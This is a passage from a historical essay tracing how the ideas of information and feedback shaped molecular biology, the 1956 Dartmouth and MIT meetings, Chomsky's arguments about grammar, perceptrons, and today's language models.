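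Six weeks later Watson and Crick used the word "information" in earnest. They had just worked out that DNA consists of two chains twisted together, each a sequence of chemical units called bases, of which there are four kinds (A, T, G and C). Their second paper on DNA, published on 30 May, called the sequence "the code which carries the genetical information". According to The New York Review of Books, Crick had already told his son in a letter that DNA is a code, and compared two genes to two pages of print. In *‘Genetical information’*, Cobb (2013) found no evidence of where the two men got the phrase, or whether either had read Shannon or Wiener.

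The code had to connect DNA with proteins, which are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid. By Shannon's measure, a base carries at most 2 bits, since it can be any of four, and a choice among twenty amino acids takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Each amino acid therefore needs at least three bases, because two carry at most 4 bits and three carry up to 6. Three bases have 64 combinations, 44 more than the twenty amino acids require.

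In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an explanation for the surplus of triplets. A chain of bases has no spaces, so a cell might start reading one base late. They looked for a set of triplets that could be read in only one way. AAA cannot belong to the set, because a row of As looks the same from any starting point, and the same is true of the three other triplets made of a single base. The remaining 60 fall into 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. ACGACG also contains CGA and GAC, so the set can include only one triplet from each group. It can therefore have at most 20 triplets, which is also the number of amino acids.

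Crick's scheme for the genetic code was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave an extract of broken cells an artificial RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) made up of one base, uracil, which RNA has in place of T. The extract produced a chain of one amino acid, phenylalanine. The triplet UUU therefore stands for an amino acid, which Crick's scheme had ruled out. Later experiments showed that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a chain. According to a Times Higher Education review of Cobb's *Life's Greatest Secret*, experiments revealed the code and none of the theorists' schemes did. Counting bits had correctly shown that two bases were too few to specify an amino acid, but it could not show which amino acid each triplet stands for.

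In a 1957 lecture, published the next year as *On Protein Synthesis*, Crick distinguished the flows of energy, matter and information in a cell, and defined information as "the specification of the amino acid sequence of the protein". This differs from Shannon's quantity. A protein of 230 amino acids, the typical size Crick gave, can hold about 1,000 bits (230 × 4.3), as can any other chain of that length. Crick's colleague Vernon Ingram had just found that in sickle-cell anaemia, which can be fatal, haemoglobin has the amino acid valine in place of glutamic acid at one position out of about 300. The normal and sickle-cell molecules have the same capacity in bits, but by Crick's definition they carry different information.

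Crick's definition also fitted an experiment that he called a model of its kind. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat had separated the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus from its protein, combined the RNA of one strain with the protein of another, and infected a plant with the hybrid. The new viruses had the protein of the strain that supplied the RNA. If that strain's protein lacked the amino acid histidine, so did the offspring's, although the plant had never been in contact with that protein. Something in the RNA had specified the protein's sequence, and the protein of the infecting virus had not passed on its own sequence.

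Crick drew a general rule, which he called the central dogma: once information has passed into protein, it cannot get out again. He admitted that the direct evidence was negligible. When biologists found in 1970 that some viruses copy RNA into DNA, an editorial in *Nature* announced that the dogma had been reversed. Crick (1970), in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, replied that he had ruled out only the unit-by-unit transfer of sequence information from protein. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, found that the rule still holds. In diseases such as scrapie, a protein makes other proteins change their shape but does not alter their sequence.

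### Feedback in a test tube

Wiener's suggestion in *Cybernetics* that enzymes are temporary Maxwell's demons gave biochemists little to test, but the idea of feedback gave them much more. *E. coli* can make all its amino acids from sugar and a few salts, and it rarely makes too much of any. Biophysicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had used radioactive carbon to show that the bacteria stop making the amino acid isoleucine when they can get it from their surroundings.

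H. Edwin Umbarger, a bacteriologist at Harvard Medical School, worked out how isoleucine controls its own production in the cell (Neidhardt 2014, *H. Edwin Umbarger*). Cells make isoleucine from another amino acid, threonine, in five steps, each with its own enzyme. One afternoon Umbarger was going over the evidence with a colleague, Harold Amos, when they realised that they could explain it if isoleucine blocked the first enzyme, threonine deaminase. Barbara Brown, who had been measuring that enzyme the same day, tested the idea in three tubes and found that isoleucine did inhibit it. Umbarger published the result in 1956 as evidence for a "negative-feedback mechanism" and compared the cell with automatically controlled machines.

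A simplified calculation shows how the loop works. Suppose the first enzyme can start 100 molecules a second on their way to isoleucine, and that a certain concentration of isoleucine, *K*, halves its speed:

speed = 100 / (1 + concentration / *K*).

If the cell uses 50 molecules a second, the concentration settles at *K*. If use falls to 25, isoleucine accumulates until it reaches 3*K*, where the enzyme also runs at 25 molecules a second. Without the inhibition, 75 surplus molecules would accumulate every second. Real threonine deaminase responds more steeply, which holds the concentration closer to one level. A person sets the level on a thermostat, but in the cell it depends on how tightly isoleucine binds to the enzyme, which natural selection can adjust.

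Umbarger then used the logic of control to predict an unknown enzyme. Bacteria without sugar can live on threonine by breaking it down. If isoleucine in their surroundings blocked the only enzyme that does this, they would starve even with threonine available. He reasoned that *E. coli* must have a second threonine deaminase that isoleucine does not affect, and in 1957 he reported that it does. This is a better test than the cat experiment of 1946, because Umbarger predicted a part of the cell that nobody had known about.

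It is less clear how much of this work biologists owed to cybernetics. Umbarger credited a 1950 remark by the biochemist Bernard Davis that a small molecule might be the raw material of one enzyme and the "governor" of another. The word "governor" came from steam engineering, and the decisive clue came from experiments with radioactive carbon. Cybernetics supplied the name "feedback" and a reason to look for similar loops elsewhere. In 1956, the year of Umbarger's paper, Arthur Pardee and Richard Yates reported that the end product of another chain of reactions inhibits the chain's first enzyme.

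At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Jean-Pierre Changeux, a student of Jacques Monod, repeated Umbarger's experiments. As *Wandering about allostery* recounts, he found evidence that the controlling molecule and the raw material bind to different places on the enzyme. The controlling molecule therefore does not need to resemble the raw material, so in principle any small molecule could come to control any enzyme.

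Monod and François Jacob found a second kind of control, over whether a cell makes an enzyme at all. *E. coli* makes the enzyme that splits lactose, or milk sugar, only when lactose or a similar substance is present. With Pardee, Jacob and Monod mated bacteria so that working genes for the enzyme and for its regulation entered cells that lacked both. The cells began making the enzyme within minutes, with no sugar present, and stopped an hour or two later. The regulator gene evidently makes a substance, the repressor, that takes time to build up and then shuts off the enzyme's gene. Lactose removes the repressor, rather than prompting production directly as biologists had assumed, and the enzyme then uses up the lactose.

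In a 1961 paper, François Jacob and Jacques Monod wrote that the genes contain a "program" for making proteins and the means of controlling its execution. In 1965 *The Control of Biochemical Reactions*, an article for general readers in Scientific American, described the cell as a factory with two feedback systems, one for the production of enzymes and one for their activity. Monod later called a chapter of his book *Chance and Necessity* "Microscopic Cybernetics".

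The two borrowed ideas, information and feedback, sometimes competed. Nanney (1989), in *Metaphor and Mechanism*, recalled that the picture of genes as a library nearly disrupted a merger of cybernetics with the study of regulation in the 1950s. The library picture explains where the instructions are, but a liver cell and a nerve cell have the same library and use different parts of it. Explaining that difference requires a theory of control.

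### Whether genetic information is only a metaphor

In *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000), the historian Lily Kay argued that molecular biologists adopted the vocabulary of information theory without its mathematics. Shannon's "information" was already a metaphor, so in her view genetic information was "a metaphor of a metaphor" and referred to nothing definite. She traced the term's appeal to the prestige of wartime and Cold War technology. Shannon had warned in 1956 that exciting words from his theory would not solve other sciences' problems.

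Kay was right about Quastler's programme, which produced numbers that nobody could use, and right that Crick's definition of information contains no probabilities. But Crick's "information" did refer to something real, the order of units in a chain, and the virus experiment would have come out differently if the protein had specified that order. Stegmann (2016) made a related case for the word "code" after studying the letters and papers of Crick and his circle from 1953 to 1958. He concluded that they used it for rough sketches of a physical mechanism that could put amino acids in order, which is a legitimate use of metaphor in science.

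In *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000), the biologist John Maynard Smith made the stronger claim that genes carry information in the sense that a weather forecast does. A forecast can be mistaken, unlike a dark cloud, which is also a sign of rain. He thought genes were like forecasts because natural selection has shaped them to produce particular results and they can fail to do so. He added that the link between signal and result is often arbitrary, as Monod had stressed about the molecules that control genes.

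Critics replied that Shannon's measure does not single out genes. In many turtles, nest temperature determines sex. If half the nests are cool and produce only males, and half are warm and produce only females, the temperature gives one bit about a hatchling's sex, as much as the father's X or Y chromosome gives in humans. Maynard Smith could answer that selection did not shape the weather to make turtles, but that answer relies on the history of selection rather than on a measure of information.

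The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith took a middle position, that genes code only for the sequence of amino acids. Phenylketonuria shows why this limit matters. Children with the disease have two faulty copies of one gene and cannot process the amino acid phenylalanine. They develop severe intellectual disability on an ordinary diet, but most do not if they start a special diet soon after birth. The gene specifies a faulty enzyme on either diet, so it does not encode the disability.

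In 2015 the philosopher Paul Griffiths and colleagues revived Shannon's measure to quantify how specifically a cause controls its effect. They proposed counting the bits of information that changes in the cause convey about the effect. Switching the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA on or off conveys at most one bit, because it determines only whether a copy is made. Choosing the bases of a stretch of DNA 1,000 units long can convey 2,000 bits, because it determines which copy is made. Crick's idea can therefore be measured in Shannon's units. The measure also makes DNA's special role a matter of degree, since other molecules in complex organisms help determine the RNA's sequence by cutting and rejoining it.

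Biologists now also measure the capacity of signals inside cells. In 2011 Raymond Cheong and colleagues found that one common signalling pathway conveys only about one bit to a single cell, enough to detect a warning chemical but hardly enough to distinguish its concentrations. Two years later Julien Dubuis and colleagues measured four genes that help lay out the body of a fruit fly embryo. Each carries nearly two bits about where a cell lies, and together they fix its position to within about 1 per cent of the embryo's length. Unlike Quastler, both groups had a defined set of inputs and measured how often each input produced each output, so they could calculate in bits.

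There is no figure in bits for how much a whole genome specifies about a whole animal. The US National Academies describe existing theories of information as difficult to apply in biology because so much depends on context. In phenylketonuria, for example, the effect of the mutation depends on the child's diet, so a calculation in bits would have to include how often each diet occurs.

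## The two meetings of 1956: artificial intelligence and cognitive science

Like the molecular biologists of the period, researchers who wanted computers to reason took the word "information" from the new theories and gave it a meaning of their own. Two meetings in 1956 brought many of them together. Over the summer a changing group of mathematicians and engineers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to discuss what the organisers called "artificial intelligence". In September psychologists, linguists and programmers spoke at a symposium on information theory at MIT. George Miller, who had just published his paper on the number seven, later dated the birth of cognitive science to the symposium's second day. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computing and neighbouring fields.

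### The Dartmouth proposal

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, planned the summer project with Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester. Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that imitated learning by nerve nets, and Rochester had helped to design IBM's 701 computer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to pay for a two-month study by ten people. It started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it.

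The proposal lists seven problems: how to program computers to do more, how a computer might use language, how nets of artificial neurons might form concepts, how to measure the size of a calculation, how a machine might improve itself, how it might form abstractions, and what part randomness plays in creative thought. The size of a calculation matters because a computer that can test whether an answer is right can solve a problem by trying every answer in turn, but this may take far too long, as Ashby had calculated for a large homeostat. McCarthy and colleagues wanted a theory of how much work a problem requires, and computer scientists later developed the field of computational complexity to study that question.

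"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) claimed that the main obstacle to machine intelligence was people's inability to write good programs, not the speed or memory of the machines. This was too optimistic, since the methods that now work best need computers billions of times faster than those of 1955.

Shannon proposed to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain. His theorem for noisy channels had shown that people can send messages reliably over an unreliable line, and he wanted a similar theory of reliable calculation with unreliable parts. He expected this theory to need new ideas, because signals in a computer or a brain travel round closed loops, where delay matters, while a telephone line runs one way. He also wanted to design a series of artificial environments, each a little more complex than the last, and model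 brains that could adapt to them. He preferred to start with something simple, whereas other people thought first of machines that prove theorems or play chess.

Minsky hoped for a machine that would form an abstract model of its surroundings and try out actions in the model first. Rochester wanted a program with some originality, and cited Craik's idea that the brain builds small engines to imitate the world. Craik had also inspired the Ratio Club, so the plans for Dartmouth were still close to the ideas of the British cyberneticians.

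### The summer at Dartmouth

Robert Morison, who directed biological and medical research at the foundation, found the subject hard to grasp. He approved what he called "a modest gamble" of $7,500.

Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reconstructs the Dartmouth meeting from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. It ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 people who came, including Shannon, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff himself stayed throughout. Between three and eight people attended on a typical day, and in the week of 16 July there were four. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, makes the meeting sound more organised than it was, describing a group of prominent scientists who spent the summer defining a new field.

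Several cyberneticians attended the Dartmouth workshop, including McCulloch, Bigelow and Ashby, who gave a talk on the homeostat on 23 July. In their notes, Solomonoff and More mentioned its two known weaknesses, a poor memory for earlier solutions and a slow search. McCarthy thought that speeding up search was the only real problem. By Solomonoff's account, Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it.

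In August McCarthy tried to interest the group in a joint project on chess. Shannon liked chess but doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence, and Minsky strongly opposed the project. Everyone went on with their own work.

McCarthy had a useful idea while listening to Alex Bernstein of IBM describe a chess program. Suppose the program has found a move whose worst outcome scores 0 and is now examining a second move. As soon as it finds a reply to the second move that scores −2, it can drop that move without looking at the remaining replies, because the opponent can already hold the program to −2 or less. The program still chooses as well as it would have by examining every reply. Bernstein was unconvinced, but programmers still use the method, which they call alpha-beta pruning.

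Minsky proposed a program for school geometry that would draw a diagram and try to prove only statements that were true in it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working program by 1959. McCarthy advised Gelernter's project, and the difficulties he met there led him to design Lisp in 1958, which was the main programming language of artificial intelligence for decades.

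Solomonoff asked McCarthy how anyone could predict the next symbol in a long sequence that described real events. McCarthy asked him to imagine exploring an old house and finding a computer that had printed exactly his sequence and was about to print one more symbol. Wouldn't he bet that the symbol would be right? Solomonoff later turned this into a theory in which every program that reproduces the data makes a prediction, and shorter programs count for more. After 0101010101, a program that repeats "01" predicts a 0. A program that lists the ten digits one by one and then prints a 1 fits the data equally well, but it counts for less because it is longer.

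Solomonoff wrote at the end of the Dartmouth project that it "wasn't very suggestive", though he valued having written his own report there. McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the breakthrough he had hoped for did not happen. He named Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, as the stars of the show because they had a program that proved theorems.

### Automata Studies

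Shannon and McCarthy had also been editing a book, *Automata Studies*, which came out in 1956. An automaton in this sense is any device, real or imaginary, that passes from one state to another by fixed rules. The book's thirteen papers included work by Ashby, MacKay, Minsky and von Neumann.

The logician Stephen Kleene worked out exactly which patterns a net of McCulloch and Pitts's cells can recognise. They are the patterns one can build from simpler ones by joining them end to end, choosing between them and repeating them any number of times. For example, such a net can detect whether it has received an even number of impulses.

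Von Neumann's paper dealt with reliability. Suppose three copies of a machine do the same calculation and another part picks the majority answer. If the copies err independently, the majority is wrong far less often than any one copy, as with a digit sent three times over a noisy line. But if the part that picks the majority fails once in 100 times, the final answer will be wrong at least that often, however good the copies are. To avoid relying on any single part, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and counted the bundle as "on" if nearly all of its wires were. With parts that fail once in 200 times, he estimated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would go wrong nearly 3 times in 100, and a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion.

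Shannon (1958) thought the question was pressing because the brain keeps working remarkably well when disease or accident destroys many of its cells. He and Edward Moore, a colleague at Bell Labs, had found a remedy for relays that needed fewer components. It replaces each relay with two pairs wired in parallel, with the two relays in each pair wired in series. If each relay fails to close 1 time in 100 when it should, and closes 1 time in 100 when it should not, the group of four fails to close about 4 times in 10,000 and closes wrongly about 2 times in 10,000. Replacing each relay in the group with another group of four reduces the errors again.

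Both schemes resemble Shannon's coding for noisy channels, in which a longer code can reduce errors without slowing transmission. In these circuits, however, greater reliability always took more parts.

In the preface, Shannon and McCarthy discussed Turing's suggestion that a machine thinks if it can pass for a person in a written conversation. They objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a ready-made response to every possible input, and that few people would call this thinking. They argued that a better definition would have to consider how the machine arrives at its answers, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had deliberately left out in 1943.

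### Why McCarthy chose a new name

McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that Shannon wanted a modest title for the book and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy thought many of the papers were "pedestrian". When he had to name the summer project, he decided "to nail the flag to the mast" and called it artificial intelligence.

McCarthy gave another reason soon afterwards, in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics because he thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

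The linguist Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the name was a marketing term from its first use. In her view, the organisers needed a name that would cover their diverse problems, appeal to the foundation and distance them from Wiener's circle.

These reasons are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven. McCarthy's disappointment with the book is the best supported, since he gave the same account again in 2006. The aversion to Wiener is plausible but rests on what McCarthy said more than thirty years later, and his memory was imperfect. He misremembered the amount requested from the foundation as $15,000. The main text of the proposal mentions neither Wiener nor cybernetics. The aversion did not extend to Wiener's associates, since McCarthy expected Bigelow and MacKay to attend for the whole summer, though MacKay did not come.

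Bender is right that the seven problems have little in common, and any request for money is partly an advertisement. But this one worked poorly, since Morison hesitated and paid little more than half the sum requested. Bender also objects that calling the central claim a conjecture spared the organisers from supporting it or defining its terms. That is true, although conjectures are normal in research proposals. One version of the proposal, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, does define the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being.

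The name "artificial intelligence" did not quickly unite researchers, and Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing" for some years. *Conjoined Twins*, a column on the history of computing in *Communications of the ACM*, describes artificial intelligence as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support and strengthen their position in computer science.

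### The Logic Theorist

The MIT symposium took place from 10 to 12 September. It was organised by the information theorists of the Institute of Radio Engineers, whose journal had printed Shannon's warning about the bandwagon in March. McCarthy reported on the summer at Dartmouth. Rochester and his colleagues described a computer simulation of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that nerve cells which fire together form lasting groups. Such groups formed only after they revised the theory to let cells inhibit one another. Miller spoke on memory and the recoding of digits into chunks.

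Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written a program, the Logic Theorist, to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program began with five axioms and a few rules for producing new statements from old ones.

One axiom is "(A or A) → A", where the arrow means "implies". An early theorem is "(p → not p) → not p", which means that a proposition is false if it implies its own falsehood. The program can prove this theorem using the axiom.

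1. Put "not p" in place of A in the axiom, which gives "(not p or not p) → not p".
2. *Principia* defines "x → y" as "not x or y", so "not p or not p" is another way of writing "p → not p".
3. Making that replacement turns the axiom into the theorem.

If no substitution works, the Logic Theorist works backwards from the theorem. To prove B, it looks for a known statement of the form "A → B" and then tries to prove A. To prove "A → C", it looks for a known "A → B" and then tries to prove "B → C". Each attempt produces new problems, so the search branches.

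Rules of thumb, which Newell and Simon called heuristics, kept the tree small. The word was so unfamiliar at Dartmouth that the group looked it up in the mathematics department's dictionary. One heuristic compared the structure of two formulas, such as the number of different variables in each, and skipped the pair if they were too unlike. If a proof takes five steps and there are 20 possibilities at each step, a full search may have to try 3.2 million sequences. If heuristics leave three possibilities at each step, there are only 243. However, a heuristic may discard the only branch that contains a proof.

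Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order, letting it use the earlier ones to prove the later ones. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each, and for one theorem it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's.

Six months before Dartmouth, Simon had told his class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, although they had so far carried out its steps only on paper. They based their claim that it resembled human thought on a comparison with students who worked on similar problems. These students had to manipulate strings of symbols by rules without understanding the logic, which probably made them more like the program than a mathematician would be.

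In 1958 the logician Hao Wang showed that a program could prove these theorems without imitating people. His program used a systematic method and proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes of calculation. Shannon had already said of chess that a machine's strategy should suit its own abilities. Newell and Simon could answer that they wanted to explain how people find proofs, and that a faster method did not explain this.

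### Chomsky's argument about nested sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky, then 27, presented *Three Models for the Description of Language*. He asked what kind of device could produce every grammatical sentence of English and nothing else. His first candidate was Shannon's finite-state source, which had generated text such as "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Chomsky argued that no finite-state source could do this, however many states it had.

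English has pairs of words that depend on each other across a distance, such as "if" and "then", or "either" and "or". One pair can stand inside another, as in "If either it rains or it snows, then the match is off". Grammar sets no limit on how many pairs a speaker can nest this way.

Nested "if ... then" sentences, with all their other words removed, become strings of "if"s followed by the same number of "then"s. Suppose a source with only three states produces all these strings.

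1. Take the strings with one, two, three and four "if"s. For each, note the state of the source just after its last "if".
2. There are four strings and three states, so at least two strings must share a state. Suppose they are the strings with two and four "if"s.
3. What the source can do next depends only on its state. From the shared state it can finish with two "then"s, because that completes the shorter string.
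4. It can therefore also produce four "if"s followed by two "then"s, which is not allowed.

The same reasoning works for any fixed number of states, because one can always take a longer list of strings. The source must either miss some correct strings or produce some incorrect ones.

With two kinds of pair, the number of states needed grows quickly, because the source has to keep track of the order in which the pairs opened. Ten openings, each an "if" or an "either", can occur in 1,024 orders. With the shorter sequences included, the total is 2,047, so the source needs at least that many states to handle up to ten layers, while a net of ten McCulloch-Pitts cells has only 1,024.

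Chomsky's second model avoids the difficulty by using rules that add both halves of a pair at once. One rule might allow any sentence to become "if" sentence "then" sentence, and another "either" sentence "or" sentence. Applying the first rule and then the second inside it gives "if either … or … then …", and the halves always match. Linguists call this a phrase-structure grammar. Chomsky thought it was still too clumsy for English, and his third model added transformations, which turn one sentence into another, as when an active sentence becomes passive.

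### Replies to Chomsky

People cannot nest sentences very far. "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" has only two layers of nesting, and most readers struggle with it. A finite device could therefore handle every sentence that anyone will ever say. Chomsky had foreseen this reply. He agreed that a limit on nesting or sentence length would make English finite-state, but he saw no purpose in one, because it would make the description far more complicated. Similarly, someone who can multiply only small numbers in their head still knows a rule that applies to all numbers. Miller and Chomsky later attributed the difficulty to the listener's limited memory rather than to the grammar.

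The argument about nesting concerns memory, not probability. Attaching a probability to each rule of a phrase-structure grammar can produce a statistical source that is not finite-state. Shannon's measure of entropy also applies to such a source.

Chomsky had a separate argument against statistical models of grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had probably never occurred in English. A model based on how often word sequences occur would rule out both equally, yet any speaker recognises the first as grammatical. His argument holds for a model that only counts sequences, but not for one that groups similar words together. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this second kind on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability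 of the reversed one.

In 1963 Miller and Chomsky added an objection about learning. A model that took account of long stretches of text would need roughly a billion adjustable numbers, and childhood lasts only about a hundred million seconds. They thought no child could learn so much from experience alone.

Today's language models learn billions of adjustable numbers or more from experience. Nobody gives them rules of grammar, yet they almost always write grammatical English, including nested clauses and entirely new sentences. In 2025 Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes reported that OpenAI's model o1 could also analyse sentences with nested clauses and add a further layer of nesting. The models show that a system can acquire a practical command of grammar by learning to predict text, which many linguists had doubted.

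Language models do not refute Chomsky's proof. A model predicts the next token from a limited stretch of preceding text. A stretch of a million tokens, drawn from 100,000 different tokens, can have about 10⁵,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ different contents. The model is still strictly a finite-state device, but it has so many states that the limit hardly matters in practice. A model that can write and run a program can also use the computer's memory to keep count, as one of McCulloch and Pitts's nets could with a tape.

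Language models also differ from the sources Chomsky criticised. Shannon's tables had a separate entry for each sequence, whereas a language model uses the same numbers for many similar contexts and can connect a word directly with a word thousands of words before it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning approximately recovered the grammatical trees of sentences from a model's internal numbers. Chomsky was right that a good description of English needs structure of this kind, but the models show that a learner can find much of it in text.

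Public language models learn from trillions of tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words in its first decade. Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has limited models to that many words or fewer. Given pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, the best of these models assign the correct sentence a higher probability in more than 80 per cent of cases. This weakens the argument that childhood is too short for learning grammar from examples, though a child also learns from people and objects and the models mostly have only text.

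Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected in 2023 that language models would learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on altered English, for example with shuffled words or rules that depended on counting words. The models learned it less well than ordinary English. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and alterations and found that in most cases the models learned the real and altered versions equally easily. If that result holds, learning from text can produce grammar without explaining why human languages take the forms they do.

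### From measuring information to processing symbols

The formulas "p → (q → p)" and "p → (p → q)" contain the same symbols equally often, so a code based on symbol frequencies gives them the same number of bits, but only the first is a theorem of logic. The Logic Theorist had to find which formulas matched, and the number of bits in a formula did not help with that.

Newell and Simon therefore used "information" for the symbols themselves, which a program stores, compares and rearranges. They and Shaw called their programming language the Information Processing Language. Shannon had already used the phrase "information processing" in his 1953 survey of computers, where he called the automatic telephone system the largest and most reliable information processing machine in use. He also wrote there that the most exciting uses of computers were not numerical. Artificial intelligence thus continued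 Shannon's work on switching circuits and chess but made little use of his measure of information.

Aspray lists artificial intelligence among the fields that grew up around a measurable concept of information. That describes the origin of the word "information" better than it describes the field's early practice. McCarthy wrote that he knew of no important pioneer who had equated what a program knows with Shannon's measure of information. He checked Shannon's 1950 chess paper and found that it never used "information" in the technical sense.

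Feedback lost its central place partly because McCarthy thought the main task was to write programs for general-purpose computers, whereas Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had thought about building special machines. Turing was an exception, as his advice to Ashby had shown. The choice of problems also mattered. Aiming a gun at a moving aircraft or reaching for a glass requires continual correction, but a theorem does not change while a program searches for a proof.

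The cyberneticians were also divided. Wiener had broken off relations with McCulloch and Pitts around 1952. Alwis (2023) recounts in *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* that Pitts then destroyed a long thesis on randomly connected three-dimensional nets. Minsky, who had worked on learning in nets, turned to symbols after Dartmouth. He credited the change to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction, which he said had completely replaced his earlier approach.

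Something very like feedback nevertheless returned in the programs. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, which compares its present situation with its goal, identifies a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had described a torpedo in almost the same way, but the program compares symbolic expressions rather than positions.

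Psychologists kept the feedback loop more openly. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed to replace the reflex arc with a unit that tests, acts and tests again. A person hammering a nail checks whether it sticks up, strikes it, checks again, and stops when it is flush. They noted that energy or information could pass from one step to the next, but so could control, which determines the instruction to carry out next, as in a computer program.

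Xiong and Proctor think that psychology's "cognitive revolution" would be better called an information-processing revolution, and they trace it to cybernetics, information theory and statistics. McCarthy denied that Dartmouth was meant to start a revolution in psychology. He wrote that he had not been criticising anybody's way of studying human behaviour, and that only Newell and Simon, among those who attended, studied it. The two fields therefore used the Logic Theorist differently. McCarthy treated it as an example of what a machine could do, and Miller treated it as a possible theory of how people think.

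The new field also narrowed the idea of a thinking machine. Popular books of the late 1940s had called every computer a giant brain. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers in artificial intelligence counted only certain activities as thought, such as proving a theorem or learning, and excluded ordinary arithmetic. What they counted as thought changed each time programmers mastered another task.

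### The perceptron and the return of nerve nets

Good (1959), a British statistician who had worked with Turing, distinguished two ways to design an intelligent machine. One was to imitate the physiology of the brain, and the other was to analyse activities that people call intelligent. Newell and Simon had taken the second approach, while Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, took the first. In 1958 he published *The Perceptron*, a theory of how a network of simple cells could learn to recognise patterns. He thought symbolic logic was poorly suited to describing the brain, whose connections are partly random, and preferred probability.

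McCulloch and Pitts's cells did not learn, so the designer had to choose how many synapses each input needed for a cell to compute AND or OR. In a simple version of Rosenblatt's method, a unit with a threshold of two learns these numbers, called weights, from its errors. The method adds one to the weight of every active input when the unit stays silent but should fire, and subtracts one when it fires but should stay silent.

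| Training | Inputs active | What the unit does | Correction | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0 and 0 |
| To fire for both inputs (AND) | both | stays silent, wrongly | add 1 to each weight | 1 and 1 |
| Then to fire for either input (OR) | first only | stays silent, wrongly | add 1 to the first weight | 2 and 1 |
| | second only | stays silent, wrongly | add 1 to the second weight | 2 and 2 |

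After one correction the unit computes AND, and after two more it computes OR, with the same numbers of synapses that McCulloch and Pitts would have chosen. This is negative feedback, because the error produces the change that reduces it. Rosenblatt built a machine, the Mark I, that sensed images with 400 light-sensitive cells and adjusted the weights with electric motors that turned knobs. The publicity greatly exceeded what the machine could do. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the device one day to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

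A single unit cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is active, because each weight alone would have to reach the threshold, and the two together would then exceed it. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this and many stronger limits on networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer removes the difficulty, but nobody then had a good rule for correcting weights that affected the answer only indirectly. A citation analysis described in Communications of the ACM found that work on neural networks was more prominent than work on symbolic AI until the early 1960s and much less prominent in the 1970s and 1980s.

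In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised such a rule, backpropagation. It works back through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how much each weight contributed and adjusting all of them slightly. With faster computers and more data, networks trained this way overtook hand-written symbolic programs in recognising speech and images in the early 2010s. Today's language models belong to the same family of networks. In the first stage of their training, the error is the number of bits needed to encode the next token using the model's predictions, so these descendants of McCulloch and Pitts's nets are trained using Shannon's measure of information.

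Some researchers now explain neural networks in terms of information theory and cybernetics. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) interpret a network's successive layers as steps in compressing data, and add a closed loop in which a system checks and corrects its own representations. This is one theory among several, and engineers designed most successful networks by trial and error without it.

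Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, see a revival of Wiener's ideas in the study of systems whose predictions change the data they learn from. One of their examples is a traffic service that predicts a clear road, sends drivers to it and so fills it with cars. Wiener made the same point about the stock market in 1948.

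## Wiener's warning about machine purposes and Samuel's reply

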